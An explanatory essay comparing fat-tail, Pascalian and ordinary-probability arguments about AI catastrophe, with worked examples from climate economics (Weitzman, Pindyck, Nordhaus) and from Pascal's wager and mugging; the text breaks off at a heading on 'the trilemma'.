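# Fat-Tailed Distributions and Pascalian Tiny Probabilities in Arguments about AI Catastrophe

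## The two arguments and how they are confused

Debates about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction often depend on how to treat events that are rare or have never happened. The fat-tail argument is based on the statistics of disasters. In some fields a few extreme events cause much of the total harm, so a record without such events is weak evidence of safety. The Pascalian argument, named after the mathematician Blaise Pascal, is based on the size of the stakes. If the possible loss is astronomical, even a minute probability of it should determine what people do. Critics often answer one argument as though it were the other. Both also differ from the simpler ordinary-probability argument, which is that an AI catastrophe has a chance of perhaps 1% or 10%, and people act on chances of that size in daily life.

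### Etzioni's charge

In 2020 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published an article in MIT Technology Review on how to know whether AI is about to destroy civilization. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, reprints it in full. Most of the article proposes early warnings that human-level AI is getting closer, such as the arrival of fully self-driving cars. Near the end, Etzioni criticizes theorists like Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. He says they want society to plan for very unlikely disasters as though they were inevitable, because the consequences are so grave that their likelihood stops mattering. He calls this silly, since "it can be used to justify just about anything", and compares it to Pascal's argument for believing in God.

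The LessWrong writer did not defend the reasoning that Etzioni attacked. The writer answered that the chance of human-level AI arriving soon may be small but is much higher than the chance of a car accident today or a house fire, and that anyone who sees a Pascal's wager here must see one in seatbelts and insurance too. So Etzioni was objecting to a rule for making decisions, and the writer was disputing a number. (The number was also for the arrival of human-level AI. Getting from arrival to disaster takes a further estimate, which the reply does not supply.)

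Some people have made the Pascalian argument that Etzioni criticized. According to *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, people at a conference told the journalist Dylan Matthews that reducing AI risk was enormously important even if the probability of success was arbitrarily small. The question is how many other arguments for reducing AI risk fail if this one does.

### Basic terms

A probability distribution gives the probability of each value, or range of values, that a quantity could take. A severity distribution does this for the harm done by one event of a given kind, such as the deaths in a single earthquake. Its tail is the part that covers the largest values.

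Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* explains that probabilities on a bell curve drop off so quickly away from the average that one can safely ignore the extremes. Adult height roughly follows a bell curve. In a fat-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. The main example is a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a size x shrinks like x to the power minus alpha. Alpha is called the tail index, and a smaller alpha means a fatter tail. Doubling the size halves the chance of exceeding it when alpha is 1, and cuts the chance to an eighth when alpha is 3.

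Expected loss is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Expected gain is calculated the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* gives the example of a lottery with 100 tickets at $1 each and one prize of $1,000. The average ticket nets $9, but 99 tickets lose $1 and one gains $999. An expected value can be far from any actual outcome, especially when a single rare outcome accounts for most of it.

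According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "existential catastrophe" generally means human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilization. Researchers' estimates of its probability are subjective because they have no past cases to count and no standard method of calculation.

### Pascal's original wager

Pascal left the wager among unfinished notes, the *Pensées*. He did not try to prove that God exists. He argued that believing is the best bet, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* reconstructs the best-known version from three premises. If God exists, wagering for God brings an infinite reward, while every other outcome has some finite value. Rationality requires giving God's existence a probability p greater than zero. And rationality requires choosing the act with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for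 how much a person values an outcome. With f standing for the finite value of having wagered for a God who does not exist, the calculation is:

E(wager for God) = ∞ × p + f × (1 − p) = ∞

If the probability p that God exists is above zero, wagering for God has infinite expected value, while wagering against God has only finite expected value. Wagering for God is therefore better by the same infinite margin whether p is one half or one in a trillion, and evidence about God's existence matters only if it reduces p to zero.

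The philosopher Denis Diderot replied that an imam could reason the same way, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Etzioni's article gives a sharper version, in which a god promises everlasting hell for every Christian act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* also mention such a god, a "perverse master" who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't.

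### The fat-tail argument

1. Harm from events of a certain kind has a fat-tailed severity distribution.
2. Where the tail is fat, rare extreme events carry a large part of the expected loss.
3. A limited record of past events will probably contain few of those extremes, or none.
4. Therefore the average of past losses probably understates the expected loss.

Suppose every disaster of some kind kills at least 100 people, and the chance that it kills more than x people is (100/x)^1.5, a power law with an alpha of 1.5. The expected loss is 300 deaths per disaster, although half of all disasters kill fewer than 160. One disaster in a thousand kills more than 10,000, and these account for a tenth of the expected loss. A record of 100 such disasters has about a 90% chance of containing none that large. If the tail were exponential instead, with the same minimum and average, the chance of a disaster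 killing more than 10,000 would be about 3 in 10²², which is small enough to ignore.

Each premise of the fat-tail argument is a claim about the world or a mathematical consequence of one, and data can overturn the argument by showing that the tail is thin. The argument needs more than the bare possibility of an extreme event. *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to Nassim Nicholas Taleb's *The Black Swan*, makes this distinction in a footnote, where philosophers who discuss black swans are concerned with whether an exception is possible and Taleb with the oversize role that extreme events play.

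The conclusion corrects an estimate of expected loss but does not by itself determine policy. A government can weigh the corrected estimate against the cost of prevention in the usual way. For AI, the weak point is the first premise, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to which a curve could be fitted. Anyone who uses the argument must estimate the tail from other kinds of disaster and justify applying it to AI.

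### The Pascalian argument

1. An action has some probability above zero, however minute, of preventing a certain loss.
2. The loss is astronomical or infinite, so that even after multiplication by the minute probability it exceeds everything else at stake.
3. One ought to choose the action with the highest expected value, however minute the probabilities that produce it.
4. Therefore one ought to take the action.

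*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10⁴⁰ has the same expected value as a certainty of 10²⁰. If the units are lives at stake, a person who follows the rule in premise 3 must value removing that chance more than ten billion times as much as saving everyone now alive for certain. The ranking also depends on an exponent that nobody can measure. If the probability is 10⁻³⁵ instead, the expected loss falls from 10²⁰ lives to 100,000.

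The argument depends mainly on premise 3. That premise is a claim about how to make decisions, so no observation of AI systems or disasters could confirm or refute it.

The same post sets a deliberately cautious threshold of one in a million for calling a probability minute, because airlines, engineers and asteroid watchers routinely guard against risks near that level and most people consider this prudent. A commenter on the post adds that how a number was estimated matters as well as its size. A one-in-a-trillion estimate based on long astronomical observation would be no reason for suspicion, but a number that someone more or less made up could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

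In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, the philosopher Derek Leben reasons that a plausible chance of infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit, and that the destruction of humanity by AI is plausible and would be an infinite loss. Requiring plausibility excludes the wildest possibilities. But humanity might also die out because it lacked an advanced AI that could have saved it. Leben treats the two infinite losses as cancelling and favours building AI for its finite benefits. But infinity plus or minus any finite number is still infinity, so the finite benefits make no difference and the two options tie. They tie even if one catastrophe is a thousand times as probable as the other, whereas if the losses were equal and finite, the more probable catastrophe would count for more.

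### The ordinary-probability argument

1. The probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe is of ordinary size, say 5%.
2. People rightly pay to reduce probabilities of that size even when far less is at stake.
3. Some available measures would reduce the probability by enough to be worth their cost.
4. Therefore people ought to take those measures.

A 5% chance of losing all of the roughly eight billion people now alive is an expected loss of 400 million lives, without counting future generations. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) similarly calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

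This argument is distinguished by its claim about the probability of one event. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, describes asking people who work in AI safety how likely human extinction is within the next decade. They answered 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%; none answered one in a sextillion and appealed to the size of the future. The blogger, who does not share their alarm, would say maybe 1%, and notes that about 1% of people have red hair. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. People who choose to work on a danger are likely to give it a high probability, so these answers show which argument they hold but are weak evidence for its first premise.

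Even if the first premise is true, it does not establish the conclusion. A Pascal's mugging is a variant of Pascal's wager in which a stranger promises a vast reward for a small payment. Elliott Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, imagines that God will toss a coin to send everyone to heaven or to hell, and that a stranger in an alley offers to fix the toss in exchange for a wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the chance that handing over the wallet changes anything is close to zero. Thornley argues that the probability that matters is this difference-making probability, the probability that a given action prevents the catastrophe. Thornley thinks it is high enough in the case of AI, since most people are only a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company, but offers no figure. An argument that starts from an ordinary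 probability can therefore become Pascalian at premise 3 without anyone noticing.

### Sources of the confusion

The two arguments sound alike when both invoke enormous stakes. Sebastian Benthall (2026), in the sceptical essay *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, breaks risk down into the probability of a hazard, the value exposed to it and the vulnerability of what is exposed. Benthall takes the exposure to be, at most, all human life from the catastrophe until the sun burns out. Multiplying by a value that large makes any argument look Pascalian. A simple check is to count only people alive today. The expected loss is then still 400 million lives in the 5% example, but less than a ten-billionth of one life in the 10⁻²⁰ example.

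Critics have also mistaken fat-tail arguments for Pascal's. The economist Paul Krugman drew on the work of Martin Weitzman, whose dismal theorem is a result about fat tails, to argue that a significant chance of utter catastrophe from climate change should dominate cost-benefit calculations. *Pascal's Green Wager*, published in First Things, called Krugman's version an old-school Pascal's wager, then complained that it lacked the infinity that Pascal's argument needs. But the missing infinity is a reason not to call it Pascal's wager. Krugman was describing a finite disaster, and he considered it a realistic possibility rather than a minute one.

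Advocates of precaution also confuse the two arguments. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty*, on the philosopher Rupert Read's website, defends precaution against ruin, a loss from which a system cannot recover, on the grounds that more uncertainty means more scope for harm. This is close to fat-tail reasoning, but the piece also lists "a potentially infinite value" among the things that make calculation impossible. A literally infinite loss would bring back all the difficulties of Pascal's wager.

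### What a proves-too-much objection can refute

Diderot's remark about the imam is a proves-too-much objection, which puts a new subject into an argument and shows that the argument would then support a conclusion nearly everyone rejects. Etzioni's "just about anything" is another. Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom* (2016) had already asked whether terrible outcomes with exceedingly low or unknown probabilities could make just about anything a global research priority.

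Such an objection refutes an argument only if the absurd case has the same form, meaning the same pattern of premises, and satisfies every premise as well as the original did. At least one premise, or the step to the conclusion, must then be wrong. If the absurd case shares the form but lacks the evidence that makes one of the premises true of the original subject, it is a different case and doesn't refute the argument.

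The Pascalian argument needs only a probability above zero and a large enough loss, and anyone can supply both for almost any subject by making up a story, without evidence. The fat-tail argument, by contrast, does not transfer to adult height, because heights have no fat tail. Thing of Things argues that the ordinary-probability argument does not transfer to malaria vaccines, because the people who develop them do not believe the vaccines might kill everyone. This defence fails if someone puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 5% only because nobody can rule it out. They could give the same figure for the vaccines, and the objection to Pascalian arguments would then apply in full.

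An opponent can also challenge the evidence rather than the form of the argument. Etzioni did this in another MIT Technology Review dispute with Bostrom, which prompted the article *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Etzioni surveyed AI researchers and argued that their answers refuted Bostrom's data on when human-level AI would arrive. Unlike the comparison with Pascal, such a survey, if sound, bears directly on how probable a catastrophe is in the near future.

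## Probability theory: what a fat tail does to expected loss

The fatness of the tail affects both how much of the expected loss comes from rare extremes and how far a limited record understates that loss. Some economists have gone much further, concluding from fat tails that the expected loss from a possible catastrophe is infinite. That conclusion requires further assumptions about how people value losses, which the fat-tail argument doesn't need.

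### Exponential and Pareto tails

A Pareto distribution is a power-law distribution with a fixed minimum. The exponential distribution is a convenient thin-tailed comparison. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, the economist Pindyck (2010) used both to describe how far the Earth might warm by the end of this century, choosing the curves so that each gives about a 10% chance of warming by 4.5°C or more.

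| Warming of at least | Exponential | Pareto (alpha 4/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 36% | 23% |
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 6°C | 5% | 7.5% |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

The exponential curve gives higher probabilities below 4.5°C, and the Pareto curve gives higher ones above it. At 20°C the Pareto probability is nearly 400 times the exponential one. Each further degree multiplies the remaining probability by 0.61 on the exponential curve. On the Pareto curve the factor is 0.40 for the first degree but 0.94 for the twenty-first, so a world that had already warmed by 20°C would very probably warm by at least 21°C.

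The two curves differ most where there are no observations. Pindyck knows of no data that could show which is right, and notes that theoretical climate models produce thin or fat tails depending on their inputs.

### Rival definitions of "fat"

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls a tail fat when the distribution's moment generating function is infinite. For a quantity X, this function is the expected value of e^(tX), where t is any fixed positive number. Because e^(tX) grows exponentially with X, its expected value can be finite only if the probabilities of large X shrink at least exponentially. A fat tail in Weitzman's sense is therefore one that falls more slowly than exponentially. The lognormal distribution, which describes a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve, has such a tail.

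Other economists define fat tails more strictly. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reserves "fat" for power laws, which excludes the lognormal. William Nordhaus notes that the term has no generally accepted definition. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, cites a scheme in which only distributions with a limited range have thin tails, the bell curve has medium tails, and power laws have fat tails. He also objects that Weitzman's definition is circular because it defines fat tails by an infinite moment generating function, which is the condition that makes Weitzman's main theorem true.

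A distribution can meet any of these definitions and still have a finite expected loss. In *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, the philosopher Frank (2017) mistakenly equates an infinite moment generating function with an infinite expectation. A lognormal distribution has a finite mean, and so does every Pareto distribution with an alpha above 1.

### How much of the expected loss lies in the tail

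Suppose the smallest possible loss is 1, in whatever unit is convenient, and losses follow a Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = x^(−α)

For any alpha above 1 the expected loss is α/(α − 1). (At 1 or below it is infinite.) The part of it that comes from events larger than some size u is:

∫ x · αx^(−α−1) dx, from u to infinity = α/(α − 1) × u^(1−α)

Dividing by the expected loss gives u^(1−α), the share of expected loss from events above u. The table shows this share for events more than 100 times the minimum.

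| Alpha | Expected loss | Chance that an event exceeds 100 | Share of expected loss from such events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 | 0.6% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

A tail with an alpha of 3 is still fat by every definition above, yet events above 100 contribute only a ten-thousandth of the expected loss. Showing that a tail is fat is therefore not enough to show that extreme events matter much. Alpha also has to be fairly close to 1.

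The probabilities in the first two rows are at least a thousand times the one-in-a-million threshold below which *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* calls a probability "minute". They are also per event, so if 20 such events happen each year, one larger than 100 occurs about once every 50 years when alpha is 1.5, and about once every eight years when it is 1.1.

Very small probabilities begin to matter as alpha approaches 1. The worst fraction p of events accounts for a share p^(1−1/α) of the expected loss. For example, the worst millionth of events accounts for 1% of the expected loss when alpha is 1.5 and 28% when alpha is 1.1.

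### Why a record usually understates the expected loss

When alpha is 1.5, the true expected loss is 3. In half of all records of 100 events, no loss is larger than about 28, although losses above that size account for 19% of the expected loss. The average loss in those records is about 2.4.

The average of a record is an unbiased estimate of the true mean. Over a great many records, the averages would themselves average 3, because a few records contain a very large event. A single event of size 1,000 adds 10 to the average of a record of 100 events. But people usually have only one record of a given kind of disaster, and it probably contains no such event.

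As more events are recorded, the chance that their average loss falls below the true average approaches 1/α when α is between 1 and 2. That limit is two in three at an α of 1.5 and ten in eleven at 1.1, compared with one in two for an exponential tail. The typical error also shrinks more slowly when the tail is fatter. Halving it takes four times as many events for an exponential tail, eight times as many at an α of 1.5, and about 2,000 times as many at 1.1.

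Past averages thus usually understate the expected loss, but an average that already includes an exceptionally large event may well overstate it.

### The dismal theorem

So far the shape of the distribution has been known. Weitzman's dismal theorem deals with a harder case, in which people do not know how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Pindyck divides the theorem into two parts. First, not knowing the spread turns a thin tail into a fat one. Second, a fat tail combined with the utility function that economists normally use gives an infinite result.

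1. **Utility.** Let C be consumption, with today's level set at 1. The standard function is U(C) = C^(1−η)/(1 − η), where η measures aversion to risk. Economists call this constant relative risk aversion, because η stays the same however rich or poor people are. The value of a little extra consumption, or marginal utility, is C^(−η). If η is 2, people reduced to a hundredth of today's consumption value an extra unit 10,000 times as much as people do now.

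2. **The quantity to calculate.** Let Y be the natural logarithm of future consumption, and let β be a factor that discounts the future. Define M = βe^(−ηY), which is discounted future marginal utility. Its expected value, E[M], is the amount of present consumption a person would give up for one guaranteed extra unit in the future. If f(y) is the probability density of Y, then E[M] = β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy. Apart from β, this is the moment generating function of Y, which is why Weitzman defines fat tails as he does.

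3. **Known spread.** If Y follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, then E[M] = β exp(−ημ + ½η²s²). This is finite.

4. **Unknown spread.** Now suppose that nobody knows s. People start with a prior, a distribution of belief about s before seeing data, that is proportional to s^(−k). They then observe n values of Y, whose variance around μ is v. Averaging the bell curves over every value of s that remains possible gives a Student-t distribution, in which f(y) is proportional to [1 + (y − μ)²/(nv)]^(−(n+k)/2). Far from the centre this falls like |y|^(−(n+k)), which is a power law. Each bell curve in the mixture has a thin tail, but a finite number of observations can never rule out a large s, and the weight on large values of s shrinks only as a power.

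5. **The infinite result.** As y goes to minus infinity, consumption approaches zero. The term e^(−ηy) then grows exponentially while f(y) shrinks only as a power, so their product grows without limit. E[M] is infinite however many observations there are.

Weitzman proved the result for a much wider class of distributions than the bell curve, and for any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above zero as consumption approaches zero. In his application, s loosely represents climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He also names runaway computer systems among other possible cases. Millner notes that Michael Schwarz had already derived the power-law tail, and that John Geweke had shown that expected utility breaks down for some distributions of this kind. Weitzman combined the two results and applied them to climate.

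The infinity comes from very far out in the tail. Suppose η is 2, n + k is 100 and the observed spread is modest. The product in step 5 then starts to rise only when y falls below about −50. At that point consumption is about 2 × 10⁻²² of today's, far less than one cent for the entire world. Nobody has a considered view about how much worse that is than twice as much, and the utility function was never meant to describe consumption that low.

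### The value-of-life parameter and the 83% example

Weitzman does not leave the result infinite. He adds a floor D, a level of consumption below which people die, and sets the utility of death at zero. To choose D he uses a parameter λ that resembles the value of a statistical life. It is the extra consumption a person would require per unit of added probability of death, when the added risk is small. If λ is 100, a person would accept an extra one-in-a-thousand risk of dying in exchange for 10% more consumption. The floor follows from λ:

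D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1))

Weitzman takes λ to be roughly 100 for an individual life. With η at 2, this puts D at about 1% of present consumption. He thinks λ should be much higher for the survival of civilization, and a value of 1,000 puts D at about 0.1%. M can then never exceed about a million times β, so E[M] is finite. In its final form, the theorem is that E[M] grows without bound as λ does, for any given amount of data. If λ is held fixed instead, enough data will bring E[M] to its true value.

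To show how much this could matter, Weitzman gives an example with a 0.5% probability of a life-ending catastrophe, a λ of 1,000 and an η of 2. People would then give up 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. He doesn't print the steps, but they are short. With these numbers the utility function is U(C) = 1,001 − 1/C, so that today's consumption has a utility of 1,000 and death has a utility of 0. Living with the risk gives an expected utility of 0.995 × 1,000 = 995. If people pay a fraction w of their consumption to be safe, the most they will pay satisfies:

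1,001 − 1/(1 − w) = 995

Hence 1 − w is one sixth, and w is 83%.

This calculation has no fat tail and no unknown spread. It has two outcomes, today's consumption or death, and the 83% comes entirely from λ and the probability of catastrophe, q, through the formula 1/(1 − w) = 1 + λq. With a λ of 100, the answer falls to 33%. With a λ of 1,000 and a probability of one in a million, it is 0.1%, and at 10⁻²⁰ it is negligible. The example is therefore not Pascalian either, because as long as λ is finite, people will pay almost nothing to remove a small enough risk. Its result depends on an ordinary probability, half a percent, and a very high value placed on survival.

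A fat tail can still change such a figure by raising the probability that goes into it. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, supposes that warming of 10°C would mean something like the death of humanity, and that greenhouse gases settle at 800 parts per million. A Pareto tail gives such warming a probability of about 5%. American estimates put the value of a statistical life at about 200 years of average income, so each person would pay about ten years' income to avoid that risk. A bell curve that Weitzman fitted to the same central estimates gives a probability of 0.64%, which would reduce the payment to little more than one year's income. Weitzman says the calculation has serious flaws, including that it ignores the centuries such warming would take. The comparison still isolates the effect of the fat tail, which multiplies the payment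 by seven or eight.

### What the infinity depends on

Nordhaus, Pindyck and Millner all accept the mathematics of the dismal theorem but question its assumptions. One assumption is that the logarithm of consumption has a fat tail. Nordhaus works through a simpler version in which consumption itself has a power-law tail near zero. If alpha is the tail index of 1/C, the factor by which consumption has shrunk, then expected marginal utility is finite whenever alpha is greater than η, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. A fat tail therefore gives an infinite result only if the tail is very fat or aversion to risk is very strong.

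Pindyck's warming example fits this condition. He assumes that consumption C is 1/(1 + T) after T degrees of warming, so 1/C has the same alpha as the warming curve, 4/3. With an η of 2, expected marginal utility is infinite under the Pareto curve and 13 under the exponential. Pindyck concludes that any fat-tailed distribution would imply giving up all national income to limit warming even slightly. That conclusion is too strong, because in his own model a Pareto curve with an alpha of 2.5 gives an expected marginal utility of 5. Weitzman's result holds for every power law only because he applies the power law to the logarithm of consumption, where even a moderately bad draw means a near-total loss of consumption.

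The utility function is a more serious weakness. When η is above 1, the standard function gives zero consumption a utility of minus infinity. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. A society with this utility function would pay even if the chance of a collision were 10⁻²⁰, or 10 to the power of minus one million. Millner makes the point more generally. Any chance of zero consumption, however small, makes expected welfare infinitely bad, so the function leads to a Pascalian conclusion even without a fat tail.

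Pindyck proposes capping marginal utility at some very high level, arguing that zero consumption means death and that death is not infinitely bad. Millner prefers a smooth function whose marginal utility stays finite as consumption reaches zero. Either change removes the infinity, even if the tail is fat. Millner considers this the one criticism of the theorem that succeeds. But he adds that even if no individual regards any outcome as infinitely bad, the sum over a society can still be infinite when people differ in their aversion to risk, because a tiny, extremely risk-averse minority can dominate the total.

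The prior in step 4 is also disputable. Weitzman defends a power-law prior by arguing that total ignorance about s should not depend on the units of measurement. Nordhaus replies that scientists are not totally ignorant, because they know some physics and, he thinks, Antarctic ice records suggest an upper limit on climate sensitivity of about 12°C. Millner points out that the principle of maximum entropy, another standard rule for expressing ignorance, leads to an exponential prior, and says this would make the tail of Y thin.

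That is true under Millner's definition of a fat tail but not under Weitzman's, and the difference matters here. In step 3, marginal utility grows like exp(½η²s²). An exponential prior shrinks too slowly to offset this, so E[M] remains infinite. A firm upper limit on s would make E[M] finite, but Millner doubts that a limit on warming is enough, since it does not limit the damage. The usual formulas leave people with some consumption even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption can reach zero at a physically possible temperature, E[M] is infinite again.

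Nordhaus's remaining objection is that the theorem does not consider policies. It gives the value of a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption, and an infinite value for the first unit does not mean that people should give everything they have to the future. Other economists had shown that the best amount to transfer is normally well below 100%. Nordhaus adds that if no policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes would not affect the choice between policies, however much they added to the expected loss. Thornley makes a similar point about difference-making probability.

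Millner answers that real climate policy can only make extreme warming less likely, not guarantee anyone extra consumption. If the probability density of warming still falls like a power law T^(−g) under a given policy, and consumption shrinks like T^(−γ), expected welfare is finite only when g is greater than 1 + γ(η − 1). With plausible values of 2 for both g and γ, this condition fails once η reaches 1.5. So under the standard utility function, the infinite expected loss can also affect the choice of policy.

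### Weitzman's response

Weitzman had anticipated most of this. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he points out that Nordhaus uses the standard utility function in all his climate models. If that function gives absurd answers about catastrophes, Nordhaus's results also depend on an assumption that nobody can defend for extreme cases. Two years later Weitzman called infinity "a side show". Capping utility or cutting off the tail removes it. The expected loss is then finite but large, and its size depends on where the cap or cut-off goes, which economists have little basis for choosing.

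Pindyck argued, correctly, that once marginal utility has a cap, a thin tail can justify more spending than a fat one. His thin-tailed exponential curve and fat-tailed Pareto curve illustrate this. With η at 2, if marginal utility stops rising at 8°C of warming, its expected value is 12.2 under the exponential and 11.0 under the Pareto, because the exponential gives moderate warming a higher probability. If marginal utility stops rising at 15°C instead, the exponential figure is only slightly higher, at 13.0, while the Pareto figure rises by more than half to 17.0 and becomes the larger of the two.

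In *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011), the economist Simon Dietz tested the theorem's practical importance by putting fat-tailed distributions into a full climate model, with the possible loss capped at 99% of consumption. In the results Frank reproduces from the paper, a tonne of carbon dioxide does an average of $445 of damage if emissions continue unchecked and the discount rate is very low. The 5th and 95th percentiles are $21 and $1,862. With a higher discount rate and stronger aversion to risk, the average is $346. The tail matters a great deal, but these results do not support Weitzman's further suggestion that it makes the dispute over discounting secondary. Dietz found that the weight people give to the future could still change the answer.

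Weitzman also argues that people who cannot decide between a fat tail and a thin one should lean toward the fat tail in their policy rather than split the difference evenly, because the fat tail dominates any mixture of the two. Someone who thought Pindyck's curves equally likely to be right would put the chance of 20°C of warming at about 0.9%, which is half the Pareto figure but about 190 times the exponential one. The argument requires giving the fat-tailed model a substantial probability. If someone gave it only one chance in a billion and relied on the size of the losses to make up the difference, the reasoning would be Pascalian.

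## Decision theory: tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Philosophers study this kind of reasoning mainly through invented cases in which the author stipulates the probability and the prize. This leaves no data or curve fitting to dispute, so the debate is only about the rule of maximizing expected value.

### Pascal's mugging

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger.

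Yudkowsky considered an AI that assesses hypotheses by Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor. The AI gives each hypothesis a prior probability of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the hypothesis. The stranger's story is complicated, so its prior is tiny. But a short program can specify 3^^^^3, so raising the number of victims that high adds little to K. Even if the probability began with as many zeros as the Bible has letters, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 would still give practically 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky would refuse to pay, but could not say which principle of rationality justified the refusal.

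Some readers replied that the stranger might just as easily kill the people because of the payment, so the two possibilities cancel. But they would have to cancel exactly, because any remaining difference, multiplied by 3^^^^3, would outweigh everything else. A threat is presumably at least slight evidence that the person making it will carry it out.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a dialogue, uses smaller numbers and shows more clearly where the victim goes wrong. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to repay Pascal tomorrow with interest. Pascal thinks there may be a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting back ten times the contents of his wallet, but a much lower chance of getting back 2,000 times, since he doubts the mugger has that much money. So far he is safe, because his probability falls as the promise grows. Then the mugger claims magic powers and asks how likely it is that he has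 them and will use them to keep any promise he makes. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, and so gives the same probability to promises of every size. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal, so Pascal can expect to gain 100 happy days by giving up one.

Paying c for a probability p of a benefit N has positive expected value whenever p × N is greater than c. If p stays fixed, the mugger only has to name an N above c/p. If p falls as N rises, but more slowly than 1/N, a large enough N still works. The victim's utility must be unbounded, so that the mugger can always offer a bigger prize. It need not be infinite, so EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* treats the problem as separate from the paradoxes of infinity that trouble Pascal's wager.

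The fat-tail argument does not rely on the reasoning in Pascal's mugging. On a power law with an alpha of 1.5, a disaster ten times as large is about 32 times less probable, and researchers can check that ratio against records of past disasters. The mugger can promise Pascal ten times as much without Pascal considering the promise any less probable, and Pascal has no record of magical repayments against which to check his estimate.

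### Counting future lives

Real dangers can also combine tiny probabilities with enormous stakes, because so many people could live in the future. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen's 2022 doctoral thesis in philosophy, discusses the best-known calculation, which Bostrom published in 2013. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for about a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, then saves 100 million lives in expectation. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use a main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, which raises the expected number saved to 10¹⁶. With their estimate, even a 10⁻²⁰ chance of preventing extinction saves 10,000 lives in expectation.

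Unlike the mugger's numbers, these come from assumptions about population and the habitability of planets, and do not grow whenever someone doubts them. But they depend on humanity surviving for a very long time. Kosonen gives a simple model in which each century has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. Toby Ord, another philosopher, puts the risk of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. If that were the risk of extinction in every century, humanity could expect only five more centuries. With 11 billion people living 80 years each, that is about 70 billion lives, far fewer than 10¹⁶. Anyone who expects an astronomical number of future lives despite a high present risk must therefore also believe that the risk will soon fall to almost zero and stay there.

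Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* uses the 10¹⁶ figure in a Pascal's mugging. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organization is about to release a plague that will end humanity. The brewery that makes the pub's ale also develops vaccines, and it needs another £2 to keep its electricity on, so the stranger asks Pascal to buy him a pint. Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and, if the plague is real, gives the rest of the story one in a million. The pint therefore has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives, which is ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out before the billion years are up anyway. That still leaves a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days (the stranger mistakenly says 200), and Pascal buys the pint.

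Kosonen notes the obvious reply that Pascal should instead give the £2 to an organization that works on existential risk. By Kosonen's cautious figures, spending $10,000 on AI safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 10 billion. At that rate, even $2 buys a reduction of one in 50 trillion, twenty times what the pint offers. This reply gives Pascal a reason to refuse the stranger, but it leaves the reasoning intact, because the money still goes wherever it changes the probability most, however small the change.

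The stranger then warns Pascal that concern for the future of humanity will dictate his choices at every waking moment. If he drives to one grocery shop, he might collide with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. If he shops at the other, he might help keep its garish orange packaging on the shelves, where it could one day put a head of state in a reckless mood. Pascal hopes that such stories balance out, and the stranger answers that they need not balance exactly. But Pascal cannot tell which shop is more dangerous from a story he has just made up. The argument shows that an expected-value maximizer would have to care about differences that nobody can estimate.

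### The trilemma

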